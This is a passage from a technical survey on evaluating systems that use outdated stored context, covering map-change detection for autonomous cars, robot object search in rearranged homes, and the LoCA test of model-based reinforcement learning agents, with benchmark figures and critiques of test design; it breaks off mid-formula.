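Permanent changes were too rare to train on. In Pittsburgh, about 7 in every 1,000 map tiles of 30 by 30 metres changed within five months, and in Palo Alto fewer than 1 in 1,000 did. The researchers therefore kept the real changes for testing and trained their networks on recordings with correct maps, which they falsified using software. The software deleted a lane line, changed its colour or pattern, added a bike lane, or deleted or inserted a crosswalk. It followed rules to keep the edits plausible. For example, a new crosswalk had to lie at right angles to the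 lane and was more likely to appear at a junction.

The network receives a piece of the map and camera images from the same place, and decides whether they match. The researchers compared two ways of showing it the scene:

- In the driver's view, the network gets the image from the front camera and the map drawn from the same angle. Laser measurements remove any map line that a parked truck, say, would hide, because a hidden line and a deleted one look the same to a camera.
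- In the bird's-eye view, software combines 70 images from seven cameras into one picture of the road from above, which extends 20 metres from the car in each direction.

Most frames show no change, so a network that always answered "unchanged" would be right most of the time. Lambert and Hays therefore calculate accuracy separately for changed and unchanged frames and average the two:

mean accuracy = ½ (share of changed frames recognized + share of unchanged frames recognized).

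The table shows the main results. Guessing or always giving the same answer scores 50%. "Labels" are the output of another network, which marks each part of the image as road, lane marking, crosswalk and so on.

| View and input | Edited maps | Real changes | Changed frames recognized (real) | Unchanged frames recognized (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's view: map, camera, labels | 84.2% | 72.3% | 67% | 78% |
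| The same, with map or labels hidden at random in training | 83.8% | 73.4% | 72% | 74% |
| Driver's view: map only | 84.4% | 54.3% | 38% | 71% |
| Bird's-eye view: map, camera, labels | 91.3% | 67.3% | 58% | 77% |
| Bird's-eye view: map only | 89.0% | 57.5% | 50% | 65% |

Lambert and Hays conclude that the driver's view works better, but this depends on the scoring. The driver's-view scores for real changes count only what the front camera can see. When they counted every change within 20 metres, including those behind the car, the networks in the first and fourth rows scored almost the same, at 67.2% and 67.3%. Changes ahead matter most for planning, so the driver's view is probably still the better choice for a car. An operator who wants to keep a map up to date might prefer the all-round view.

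The paper doesn't give the accuracy for each type of change. In the public version of the test recordings, 82% of the changed frames have only a lane change and 12% have only a crosswalk change, partly because a repainted lane stays in view for longer. A network could therefore miss every frame in which only a crosswalk changed and lose just 6 points of mean accuracy. Such a network would serve pedestrians badly, so testers should report accuracy on crosswalk changes separately.

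### A detector that never looks at the road

The map-only rows of the table are the most useful for test designers. These networks had no camera images, so they couldn't detect whether the road had changed, yet they scored 84.4% and 89.0% on edited maps. They had evidently learned to recognize signs of editing. When the researchers examined which parts of the map had influenced one of the networks, they found oddities such as lopsided crosswalk layouts.

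On edited maps, adding the camera and labels improved the bird's-eye score by only 2.3 points and did not improve the driver's-view score. A tester who had only those maps might easily have approved a detector that ignored the road. Another version of the network, which processed the map and the camera image separately before comparing them, was 81.1% accurate on edited maps but only 49.6% accurate on real changes, no better than guessing.

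The map-only networks did slightly better than chance on real changes. A reasonable explanation is that cities often add crosswalks to junctions that have only one, so a map that shows only one is more likely than most to be outdated. A detector could use that as a clue, but it isn't evidence that the road has changed.

Any test with invented changes should therefore include a run in which the detector gets the stored context but no live evidence. If it scores well above chance, it can recognize the edits from the stored context alone. This run complements the no-store control, which removes the map and keeps the cameras.

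Even the best of these networks wrongly flagged 26% of unchanged frames. Only about one in 18,000 tiles the fleet came upon had changed, so false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Lambert and Hays say their networks are not accurate enough to use in a car. Newer networks would probably do better, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Changes to traffic signals

He, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Diff-Net*, worked on a narrower problem at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their network looks only for traffic signals that the map lacks or should no longer contain. It works in four steps:

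1. Software draws the signals on the map as plain shapes, at the places where the camera should see them.
2. One network extracts visual features from this drawing and another extracts them from the camera image.
3. The system compares the two sets of features at three levels of detail.
4. It draws a box around each signal and marks it as correct, missing from the map, or due for deletion. A temporary signal that has moved gets two boxes, one at each location.

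An alternative is to detect the signals in the image first and then compare them with the map. Detection errors carry over into the comparison, so if the detector misses a signal behind a branch, the method wrongly labels that signal as removed.

He and colleagues compared the methods using mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a system finds most of the right items and few wrong ones. On 205,076 separate images with invented changes, Diff-Net scored 87.6 out of 100 and the two-stage method scored 43.7. On short videos, a version of Diff-Net that also uses information from earlier frames scored 76.1, and the two-stage method scored 42.3.

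He and colleagues also tested both methods on 44 video clips of real changes from four Chinese cities. The version with memory identified the type of change correctly 81.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the two-stage method. These figures measure accuracy and the earlier ones measure mAP, so comparing them can't show how much harder real changes are. If the 44 clips are independent, the 95% interval around 81% runs from about 67% to 90%. They chose the clips because a signal had changed, so the test gives little idea of how often the system would raise a false alarm on an ordinary drive.

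### Deleting lines from the map

Keeping HD maps current is expensive, so much of the later research is about networks that draw the lanes from camera images while the car drives. Many of these networks can also use a prior map, made before the trip, as a guide to what the cameras can't see. Researchers then test how much worse the drawn lanes get when the prior map is wrong.

Real outdated maps are of limited use for this. *Trust, but Verify* is a public benchmark that pairs them with sensor data, although *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that none exists. Sun and colleagues explain that the benchmark doesn't include the corrected map, so there is no correct answer to score the network's map against. Researchers therefore start from a correct map and introduce errors into it.

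They also score the drawings with mean average precision (mAP). A drawn line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a limit, such as half a metre. The score averages the results over several limits and over lane dividers, road boundaries and crosswalks.

*NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a map from the free service OpenStreetMap that shows only the course of each road. For an area of 100 by 50 metres around the car, its network scored 26.6 with this map, and a version without it scored 22.4. The map made no difference for an area of 60 by 30 metres, but raised the score by 57% for 150 by 75 metres. A test that covers only the immediate surroundings would therefore miss most of what a map contributes.

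The researchers then deleted road lines at random during the test. The score fell as more lines disappeared, and with more than about 70% missing it was lower than with no map. Training with 10% of the lines missing made the decline more gradual and lowered the score only slightly when the map was complete. Training with 20% or 30% missing led to a greater trade-off between performance with complete maps and performance with incomplete ones.

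The 70% threshold has little direct meaning for an operator. Even in Pittsburgh, fewer than 1% of tiles changed in five months, so no ordinary map loses most of its lines. But the damage can be that large at a single rebuilt junction, and the car has to drive through it. Deleting map lines also simulates only new roads that an old map lacks, not closed roads that it still shows.

Monninger and colleagues also replaced the map with one from a different place, as if the car's estimated position were badly wrong. This test came closer to giving the network false information.

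| Training | Score with the right map | Score with a map of another place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct maps only | 26.6 | 17.8 |
| One map in ten from another place | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| No map at all | 22.4 | 22.4 |

The first network did worse with the wrong map than it would have without one. The second scored only 0.7 points lower with the wrong map than with the right one. The researchers describe this as high fault tolerance, but it also means the network had mostly learned to ignore the map. The robot that wiped its map before each search was robust in much the same way.

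Whether that training is worthwhile depends on how often the map is wrong. If a share p of maps comes from the wrong place, the first network, which relies on its map, scores roughly 26.6 − 8.8p, and the second, which relies on it less, scores roughly 24.7 − 0.7p. The scores are equal when p = 1.9/8.1, or about 23%. Below that share, the first network does better on average. It also does better than having no map until p reaches about 48%. An operator might still prefer the second network if the worst cases matter more than the average.

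### Damage that the network has not seen before

A network trained and tested on the same kind of map damage may learn to repair only that kind. Peng and colleagues trained their network on maps in which about half of the lines had been moved by up to 6 metres, then tested it on other kinds of damage. The network also stores what it drew a moment ago, and it scored 74.0 with an empty prior map.

| Damage to the prior map | In training? | Score |
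|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.6 |
| Single lines moved by up to 6 metres | Yes | 80.9 |
| Single lines moved by up to 9 metres | Only up to 6 metres | 80.3 |
| Up to ten lines added | No | 85.2 |
| Up to ten lines deleted | No | 82.5 |
| Whole map moved by up to 9 metres | No | 74.6 |
| Whole map turned by up to 15 degrees | No | 77.0 |
| Empty map | Yes | 74.0 |

The score never fell below the score with an empty map, which is encouraging because the network had not been trained on these kinds of damage. The last two kinds simulate errors in the car's estimate of its own position. Only the additions, deletions and moved lines resemble changes in the road.

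The tiny loss from added lines may understate their effect on driving. The network assigns a confidence score to each line it draws, and mAP gives little weight to wrong lines with low scores. A low-confidence line for a lane that no longer exists would therefore barely lower mAP, but a planner might still brake for that lane or steer around it, depending on the confidence it requires.

Peng and colleagues also tested the network with a map that was entirely wrong but looked like a real road, which they made by reflecting the correct map along the direction of travel. In the examples they show, the network drew the true layout. They give no scores for this test and say they have not validated the network's robustness in the real world.

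How the network learned to use the map greatly affected its scores. A version trained with a map in every example scored 82.9 with a damaged map but only 16.6 without one. Peng and colleagues reduced this gap by leaving the prior map out of most of the training examples, and in half of them also leaving out the network's earlier drawings. This lowered the score with the damaged map by two points and raised the score without a map to 74.0.

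### Why a change detector did not help MapEX

Sun and colleagues tested their network, MapEX, on more heavily damaged maps. They deleted half of the lane dividers and crosswalks, added some false crosswalks and slightly distorted the whole map. MapEX scored 85.9 with the damaged maps and cameras, and 73.3 with the damaged maps alone. The network it builds on, which uses only cameras, scored 61.4.

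These results probably overstate how well MapEX would handle a real outdated map. The training maps had the same kinds of damage as the test maps, and the damage distorted road boundaries but removed none. MapEX drew 97.4% of boundaries to within half a metre, compared with 39.6% for the camera-only network. The cameras alone can't explain that precision, so either the distortion was too small to matter or MapEX had learned to reverse it. The scores for dividers (84.6) and crosswalks (74.1) are a better guide to how it would perform with a real outdated map.

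In another test, half of the maps were correct and half had this damage. Sun and colleagues added a change detector, an extra part of the network that estimates whether the map contains any error. If the detector found none, the system returned the stored map instead of the network's own drawing. The score was 93.0 with the detector and 93.1 without it.

According to Sun and colleagues, MapEX already recognizes correct maps and copies them. Its average score of 93.1 supports this. If it scores about 86 on the damaged half, it must score close to 100 on the correct half, so the detector can improve almost nothing there. For damaged maps, the system uses its own drawing anyway, so even a perfect detector would make no difference.

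Sun and colleagues measured only how a change detector affects the drawing. A detector might still be worth having for other reasons, such as warning the planner or showing the operator which street to survey again. The damage in their test was also much easier to spot than the real changes in *Trust, but Verify*, where 90% of a scene may still match the map.

### Roads that the network has memorized

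The scores without a map may depend on old maps more than they appear to. Peng, Sun and their colleagues all used the standard split between training and test drives in nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) warn in *D2HDMap* that many of the test drives pass through the same places as the training drives. A network can then memorize the streets, so its weights act as a stored map even when it is given none.

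Shon and colleagues retrained Peng and colleagues' network on data split so that the training and test places don't overlap. It scored 80.7 with a correct map and 38.4 without one, far below the 74.0 that Peng and colleagues reported without a map. Harder streets or details of the set-up may account for some of this difference, but memorization probably explains a good part of it. To learn how a car would cope without its map, a tester should therefore use streets that were not in its training data. On familiar streets, the no-map score may be too high, making the map look less valuable than it is.

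The drop of 42.3 points mostly reflects how much a full and correct map had helped. Without their maps, that network and the one built by Shon and colleagues scored almost the same, with theirs at 37.8. Shon and colleagues instead attribute the drop to over-reliance on the map. They prefer a simpler prior map that shows only the path along the middle of each lane, because removing it lowers the score by just 7 points. A tester has to give a network a wrong map to find out whether it relies on its map too much. Shon and colleagues did this for their own network by adding errors to the car's position, which shifted and turned the map. With typical errors of 2 metres, the score fell from 44.8 to about 32, lower than the 37.8 without the map. The map may not be the only cause, because the same errors also misplaced the earlier drawings that the network remembers.

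### From map accuracy to driving safety

Suppose a road has ten lane lines and the city moves one of them by 3 metres. A network that copies the old map still gets nine lines right, but this high average does not mean the car is safe if the moved line separates it from oncoming traffic. Mapping scores also give a line behind the car the same weight as one in front.

Recordings also don't show how errors build up, because they don't change with the system's actions. If the network had been steering, one wrong line might have taken the car out of its lane and made the next image harder to interpret. Only a closed-loop test shows this, where the system's decisions move the car and determine what its sensors detect next.

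How early a car recognizes a change also matters. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h recognizes a change 30 metres ahead, the maximum range of the network by Peng and colleagues. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 14 metres before braking and 19 while braking, so it stops about 3 metres past the change. Recognition at 40 metres would leave enough room, but a mapping score doesn't show when the network first got the line right.

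*Trust, but Verify* includes a good case for a closed-loop test, a three-lane road that the city converted to two lanes. A tester could build both versions in a simulator and run the crossed comparison on them, leaving out the no-map runs if the software can't drive without a map. The simulated traffic has to follow the current markings, since a car in the wrong lane may be safe on an empty road. The runs should record at least these results:

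| Result | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Distance from the change when the planned path first fits the new road | Early recognition leaves time for gentle braking |
| Collisions, near misses and departures from the lane | These show which map errors are dangerous |
| Traffic rules broken, such as failing to yield at a new crosswalk | A car can break a rule without hitting anything |
| Hard braking and needless stops on unchanged roads | False alarms can also cause crashes |
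| What the car does after it flags the map | Stopping in a busy lane may be worse than driving on slowly |

Simulated camera images may omit details such as faint traces of old paint, which could help or mislead a detector. The most important cases are worth testing again on a closed track, where a team can repaint the lanes and load the earlier map.

The same comparison would help to explain a real crash. A car that crashed where its map was outdated may have ignored the old lines or made a mistake that it would have made anyway, so an outdated map isn't enough to show that the map caused the crash. An investigator needs the map version on board, the date on which the road changed and a record of the lines that the planner used. Rerunning the approach in a simulator with a corrected map would then show whether the car would probably have avoided the crash.

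## Testing robots with old indoor maps

A household robot usually has more time than a car to respond to an error in its map. If the map shows a kettle on a counter and the counter is empty, the robot can stop, look around and search elsewhere. An outdated entry is more likely to cause a long detour than a crash, so a test has to measure detours as well as failures.

In the usual test, a robot has to find several objects in the same house, one after another, and some objects are moved between searches without the robot seeing. The robot keeps a map of what its cameras have recorded, so it may map the third object's location while still looking for the first.

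### How EvoNav-Bench rearranges a house

EvoNav-Bench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has three to five searches per house. Before each search after the first, there is a 50% chance that the software rearranges a room. Four principles govern the changes:

- Only one room changes at a time, so most of the map stays correct.
- The software favors rooms that the robot has probably visited, because a change in a room it has never seen can't make its map wrong.
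- The robot doesn't see the change happen, because it gets no camera images between searches. The software also avoids the room where a planned reference route would have left the robot, but the tested robot may have taken another route and stopped in the room that changes.
- Objects end up in plausible places, and a route planner confirms that the robot can still reach the target.

| Kind of change | Share of changes | What the software moves |
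|---|---|---|
| Salient object | 50% | One large object, such as a desk, with everything on it |
| Retained groups | 40% | Everything in the room, but a desk and its chair stay together |
| Full shuffle | 10% | Everything in the room, each object separately |

About half of the searches follow no new change, and 37.9% of the targets have moved at some point before the robot searches for them. Wang and colleagues ran 365 of the 3,098 searches in the full test set.

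The success rate is the share of searches in which the robot stops within 2 metres of the target. As before, path-weighted success gives successful searches lower scores for longer detours.

The 2-metre limit is rather generous for a test of outdated maps. If a chair has moved 1 metre, a robot that stops beside the chair's old position will often pass. The limit also applies through walls, so a robot in the next room could pass. A tester should use a tighter limit or leave out objects that have moved only a short distance.

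### Keeping, clearing or correcting the map

A robot using one of the three simple strategies introduced earlier keeps all stored object positions, clears the map before each search, or corrects an entry after failing to find the object there. To correct entries, the robot uses a vision-language model (a language model that also processes images) to check whether the object is in view when it reaches the stored position. If it isn't, the robot deletes the entry and chooses where to look next.

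| | Keep | Clear | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect perception** | | | |
| Success, all searches | 61.1% | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| Success, target moved | 54.1% | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Success, target not moved | 65.1% | 61.4% | 66.3% |
| Path-weighted success | 48.8% | 45.1% | 53.3% |
| **Camera recognition** | | | |
| Success, all searches | 42.2% | 46.8% | 49.0% |
| Success, target moved | 29.4% | 44.0% | 52.3% |
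| Success, target not moved | 50.0% | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| Path-weighted success | 32.5% | 29.6% | 35.8% |

With perfect perception, the simulator labels every object in view correctly. The rows for moved and unmoved targets leave out the first search in each house, when nothing has changed yet.

With perfect perception, keeping the map gives a success rate 3.7 points higher than clearing it when the target hasn't moved, and 6.5 points lower when it has. Wang and colleagues don't calculate a break-even point, but from these figures the two strategies would do equally well if about 36% of the targets had moved (3.7/(3.7 + 6.5)). If more had moved, a robot would find more targets by clearing its map. The actual share was close to 36%, which explains why the two strategies had almost the same overall success rate.

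The estimate is very uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 166 unmoved and 109 moved targets, so the differences amount to only six searches in the first group and seven in the second. If three searches in each group had ended differently, the break-even share could have been as low as 16% or as high as 60%. Path-weighted success is still 3.7 points higher overall when the robot keeps the map, because a correct entry often leads it straight to the object. An operator who cares about time or battery life would therefore keep a map for longer than the 36% break-even share suggests.

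As before, the break-even share should be compared with the share of requests, not of objects in the house, because people probably ask a robot for keys and cups more often than for wardrobes, and keys and cups move much more.

In the test with perfect perception, correcting the map did better than clearing it on both moved and unmoved targets, so there is no break-even share. Some of its advantage may not come from fixing outdated entries. Calculated from the percentages, correcting found about 61 of the 90 first targets, compared with 56 for keeping the map, before any object had moved. That difference could be due to chance, or the check on arrival may also catch objects that the robot had mistaken for the target.

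Moving a target makes a robot's map wrong only if the robot had already recorded that target. In the comparison of unchanged and changed homes described earlier, Wang and colleagues therefore led each robot past the next target before the search began. In the unchanged house, robots that kept their map did better than robots that cleared it, but they did worse after the change. Performance dropped less for robots that corrected their map than for those that kept it. It also dropped less for MSGNav, a published navigation system that checks whether it has reached the target.

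### Recognition errors

With camera recognition, the break-even share falls to about 4%, because keeping the map gains 0.6 points on unmoved targets (a difference of one search) and loses 14.6 points on moved ones. A wrongly recognized object also stays on the map and can mislead the robot in every later search, even if nothing has moved.

Recognition errors hurt the map-keeping strategy more than moved targets did. Replacing perfect labels with camera recognition lowered its success rate by 19 points, while with perfect labels its success rate was 11 points lower on moved targets than on unmoved ones. MSGNav, which has several mechanisms for handling recognition errors, dropped only from 59.2% to 54.8%. It had the highest success rate with camera recognition, although all three simple strategies had beaten it with perfect labels. A tester who used only perfect labels would therefore have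 chosen a different system. The camera results may still be too optimistic, because the simulator supplied the map of free floor space for nearly all the methods.

Poor recognition also makes it harder to tell when an entry is outdated. *OmniNav* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an object missing from its expected place may have moved, but it may also be hidden, or the detector may have missed it. The system keeps a probability for each stored object and deletes the entry only when the probability falls below a threshold.

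Suppose a robot is 90% sure that a kettle is on the counter, and its detector misses a visible kettle 30% of the time. After one look without a detection, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.3/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1), or 73%. A second look without a detection, from another angle, lowers it to 45% if misses on the two looks are independent. With a detector that misses only 5% of visible kettles, one look would lower it to 31%. The number of checks needed before deleting an entry therefore depends on the detector, so a tester who changes the detector should set that number again.

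### Small objects and maps that start empty

*Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well robots find portable things such as spoons, balls and tools. Its benchmark, LiSoNav-Eval, has 1,199 searches in 28 scanned buildings, and 45.5% of the targets have moved. Each robot starts with an empty map and builds it during the searches.

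This lets testers count how many of the moved objects a robot had seen before they moved. The share ranged from 42% to 74%, depending on the method. The robot had no old position stored for the other moved objects, so failing to find them is weak evidence about the effect of outdated maps. IVAM-Nav, the system that Huang and colleagues propose, did 12.1 points worse on moved than on unmoved targets when it had seen the target before, but only 3.1 points worse when it hadn't. A tester who combines the two groups will underestimate the harm from outdated map entries.

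IVAM-Nav stores the camera position of each useful view. When it returns to check an entry, it looks from the same position, so a difference between the images is more likely to come from a real change. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of its memory on 245 of the searches.

| Memory between searches | Success | Path-weighted success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 9.2% |
| Kept but never updated | 24.9% | 14.2% |
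| Kept and updated | 36.7% | 21.4% |

A memory that the robot never updated lowered success by 8 points compared with no memory, but raised path-weighted success by 5 points. The robot failed more often, but its successful searches took much shorter routes. Even with the updated memory, the robot found only nine more objects than with no memory. The updated memory mainly shortened the robot's travel, which measuring success alone would barely show.

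Huang and colleagues also ran the same subset without moving any objects, and report that IVAM-Nav lost the least from the changes. This is true only of relative losses. IVAM-Nav's success rate fell by 10% of its original value, from 40.8% to 36.7%, while that of another system, AstraNav, fell by 25%, from 14.7% to 11.0%. In percentage points, IVAM-Nav lost slightly more, 4.1 against 3.7. AstraNav's relative loss is larger because it found few objects even when nothing moved. A report should give the scores with and without the changes rather than just the drop.

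### Repeated moves

A robot that fails to find a cup on a table may find it elsewhere but leave the old entry in its map. A test that moves each object only once would count this as a complete recovery, even though the old entry could send the robot back to the table the next day.

*HSGNav* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its system stores furniture as fixed objects and the things on it as provisional entries. When a robot reaches a table and finds no cup, it can delete the cup's entry without changing the table's. The researchers moved each target object to a different piece of furniture three times and had the robot search for it after each move. They then had the robot search once more without moving the object. The results table compares the full system with a version that still checks each place on arrival but doesn't delete the entries it rejects.

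| Rejected entries | First move | Second move | Third move | Final search, no further move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.4% | 80.4% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Kept | 82.4% | 70.6% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

After one move, the two versions had the same success rate. After the third, the version that kept rejected entries was 17.6 percentage points behind. In 27.5% of its final searches, it returned to a place where it had already failed to find the object, and the object still wasn't there. The full system did so in 3.9%. The final search allowed only one attempt, while each search after a move allowed three, so the stricter limit may explain part of the last drop in both rows. The 51 sequences cover only 17 combinations of house and target, each run three times.

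Deleting entries is risky if the robot's check is wrong. The system was correct in 86.8% of 212 such checks. When it wrongly deleted an entry, later views restored the information in 93.3% of cases. Deletion would be much riskier for a robot that rarely revisits the same places.

Liao and colleagues also built FAROS-Bench, a benchmark of 210 searches in seven houses. In each run, the robot searches for ten objects in turn. The first, fifth and tenth searches are for the same object, which is moved before each repeat. HSGNav succeeded in 24 of the 42 searches for a moved object (57.1%), compared with 11 (26.2%) for MSGNav and 9 (21.4%) for 3D-Mem, another published system. Without deletion, HSGNav succeeded in 21, which is hard to distinguish from 24 with so few searches. The sequences with three moves are much better evidence that deletion matters.

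A robot can also avoid the problem by leaving small objects off its map. *Decide Before You Move* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores only the walls and large furniture. When someone asks for a cup, a language model rates how likely cups are to be near each kind of furniture, and a second model plans a route past the best places. In simulated buildings, this method found 70.3% of the targets, compared with 62.0% for an existing method that was also given the walls and some of the furniture. The map can still become outdated if someone moves a dining table, and the robot never benefits from having seen the cup an hour ago.

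### Predicting where an object has gone

Many household objects follow a routine. A mug may go from the cupboard to the table to the sink each day, so the time since a robot last saw it is a clue to where it is now. In *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) built a map called PredictiveGraphs that uses this clue.

For each object, the map lists every surface where the robot has seen it and estimates the probability that the object is there at a given time. The estimate combines recent observations with a routine learned from earlier scans. If the last observation was at time t_N, its influence on the choice between "present" and "absent" at time t depends on the weight

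α(t) = exp(−α₀(t − t_N)).

With the α₀ used in the navigation tests, the weight falls to about 1% after 30 minutes, after which the estimate relies almost entirely on the routine. The robot visits the most probable surface first. If no surface has a probability of at least 20%, the robot reports that the object is absent.

The researchers tested this with a real robot in a three-room laboratory. Over three weeks, they moved 21 objects by hand on a schedule and scanned the rooms every two hours during the day. The robot then answered 100 requests, each up to a week after the last map update. It had two attempts at each request.

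| Method | Not moved (40) | Moved (40) | Absent (20) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last recorded position | 77.5% | 0% | 50% | 41% |
| DualMap, which updates its map but doesn't predict | 62.5% | 35% | 35% | 46% |
| HOMER, another method that predicts | 45% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| PredictiveGraphs | 70% | 65% | 75% | 69% |

For absent objects, the score is the share of requests on which the robot correctly gave up. The overall results depend heavily on the researchers' choice to make 40 of the 100 targets moved objects. PredictiveGraphs did 7.5 points worse than using the last recorded position on unmoved objects and 65 points better on moved ones. Leaving out absent objects, prediction would therefore score higher if more than about 10% (7.5/72.5) of the requested objects had moved. The 7.5-point difference comes from only three requests, so the 10% figure is rough.

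A learned routine is also stored context and can go out of date, for example when someone starts working from home. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues simulated this by changing the routines after training. With perfect recognition, PredictiveGraphs succeeded on 83.2% of 125 requests, and a version that used only the learned routine succeeded on 72.0%. With camera recognition, the scores were 55.4% and 52.0%, so recognition errors removed most of the advantage.

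The tests probably make prediction look better than it is, because the researchers moved the objects according to schedules they had written themselves. The paper's only records of natural behavior are of cars in two parking lots. On those records, the part of the system that estimates whether something is present did about as well as its predecessor on most measures, whereas on an invented weekly schedule its average error was 36% lower than its predecessor's.

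### What simulated moves leave out

The way a benchmark moves objects can decide which system wins. EvoNav-Bench moves them to random plausible places, so the time of day doesn't help a robot predict where they are. The tests of PredictiveGraphs move objects according to routines, which a predictor can learn. Real homes are presumably somewhere in between.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark never adds or removes objects, never opens or closes doors or drawers, and uses no data on what people do. In a real kitchen, someone may put a cup in a closed cupboard, where it is present but hidden. LiSoNav-Eval and FAROS-Bench leave the large furniture in place, which suits systems that use furniture as fixed reference points. In all three benchmarks, objects stay still while the robot searches, whereas in a real home someone may put the cup on the table just after the robot has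 checked there.

Real-world trials avoid some of these gaps but are usually small. In *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026), a robot carried out seven searches in a row after people had moved objects. It travelled 76 metres when it corrected its map and 103 metres when it didn't, because it kept returning to the objects' old positions. The 35% increase is a useful measure of how much farther a robot travels with an outdated map, but it comes from a single sequence of searches.

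A tester could get more realistic moves without running a robot for months. A household could note the positions of 20 often-used objects every morning and evening for three weeks, producing 840 entries. Replaying these in a simulator would test the robot on moves that people actually made. By combining the notes with a list of what the household asks for, the tester could also tell whether the share of requested objects that had moved is nearer to 5% or 40%.

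## Testing learned world models after a local change

A robot with an indoor map can correct the entry for a cup without changing the rest of the map. A neural world model has no separate entries to correct. When one room changes, the model has to change its predictions for that room and keep the others, which is hard because many of its predictions depend on the same weights.

### Learning a model and planning with it

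In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. A model-free agent learns directly how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation. A model-based agent learns to predict the situation and reward that follow an action, and uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

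A model-based agent should therefore cope better with change. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sudden roadblock. An agent with a model of the roads has to correct only one prediction before it can plan a new route from anywhere in town, while a model-free agent has to relearn what to do street by street.

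Researchers usually judge model-based agents by how quickly they learn a single task that never changes. This is a poor test of adaptation, because the model needs to be accurate only along the route the agent normally takes. After a change, the best route may run through places where the model's predictions are poor.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced a test of this ability, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). They based it on experiments that neuroscientists use to tell whether a rat or a person is planning. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified it to these steps:

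1. The tester builds an environment with two goals. Reaching the first earns a reward of 4 and reaching the second earns 2. Around the first goal is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave.
2. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it does about as well as possible. From most places, the best choice is to head for the first goal.
3. Without telling the agent, the tester lowers the first goal's reward to 1. Training continues, but every run now starts inside the zone, so the agent experiences only the part that changed.
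4. From time to time, the tester switches off all learning and runs the agent from starting points all over the environment. It should now head for the second goal from almost everywhere outside the zone.

An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible score both before and after the change. If it never did well on the original task, the test is inconclusive.

The restriction in the third step is essential because a model-free agent that could roam freely after the change would eventually relearn the task too. Unlike the crossed comparison, which keeps each store fixed, this test lets the agent update its store and checks whether its plans reflect the update.

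A tester can add a final stage in which the agent trains everywhere again. If it still does badly, it may be unable to learn the new task, or its learning rate may have fallen too low to adapt to any change. The original version of the test scored agents only in this stage, by how much retraining they needed. Wan and colleagues argue that this score is informative only when it is zero, because many techniques unrelated to planning can speed up retraining.

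### A corridor with two goals

For example, suppose a corridor has five cells, a to e, with the first goal just past the left end and the second just past the right end. Cell a is the zone, and the only way out of it is to reach the first goal. The agent prefers rewards that come sooner, so a reward R that it collects on its nth move is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹R.

| Start | Going left, before the change | Going left, after the change | Going right |
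|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3.60 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| c | 3.24 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| d | 2.92 | 0.73 | 1.80 |
| e | 2.62 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

Before the change, going left is better from all four cells. Afterwards, going right is.

A model-free agent still has the values it stored for both directions before the change. Its new training starts only in cell a, where it learns that moving left now brings a reward of 1. It never revisits the other cells, so their stored values don't change and it still walks left from all of them. An agent that plans also corrects one number, the predicted reward for moving left from a, but it then uses its model to recalculate the values of the other cells. It turns right in those cells even though it hasn't visited them since the change.

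But a correct model isn't enough. Suppose an agent recalculates the value only of the cell it is standing in. After the change, it has the new value of 1 for a but the old values of 3.60 for b, 3.24 for c and 2.92 for d. From c, it looks one move ahead and goes left, because b has a higher value than d. From b, it goes right, because c now has a higher value than a. It moves back and forth between b and c until time runs out.

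Wan and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a larger grid, where they compared three simple model-based agents that had learned the original task about equally fast. The agent that recalculated only its current cell failed. The agent that predicted two moves ahead from the first move alone also failed, because it had learned what usually followed that move under its old policy. In the corridor, such a model would predict that moving right from c leads back to c, because the agent used to move left next. The only agent to pass predicted one move at a time and recalculated cells chosen at random from the whole grid.

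The two failing agents also scored lower than a model-free agent, which kept walking to the first goal and collecting a reward of 1 while the other two wandered and mostly collected nothing. A tester who compared only the scores might conclude that the model-free agent had adapted best, although it hadn't changed its route.

### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

MuZero, which learns to play Atari video games from relatively little experience, was the first well-known agent to fail. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a simple simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. It did not adapt effectively. Wan and colleagues think part of the reason is that MuZero, much like the agent that walked back and forth, updates its estimates of future reward only for situations it has visited.

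They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from images, on a simulated two-jointed arm that has to hold its tip over one of two targets. Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt after the change. The agents date from 2019 and 2020, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the explanation for their failure applies to any neural network that learns from stored experience.

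Both agents keep a replay buffer, a large store of past experience, and train their world models on random samples from it. After the change, the buffer still holds many samples in which the first target earns 4. If a share x of the samples for that target is out of date, a network that predicts their average gives

4x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 3x.

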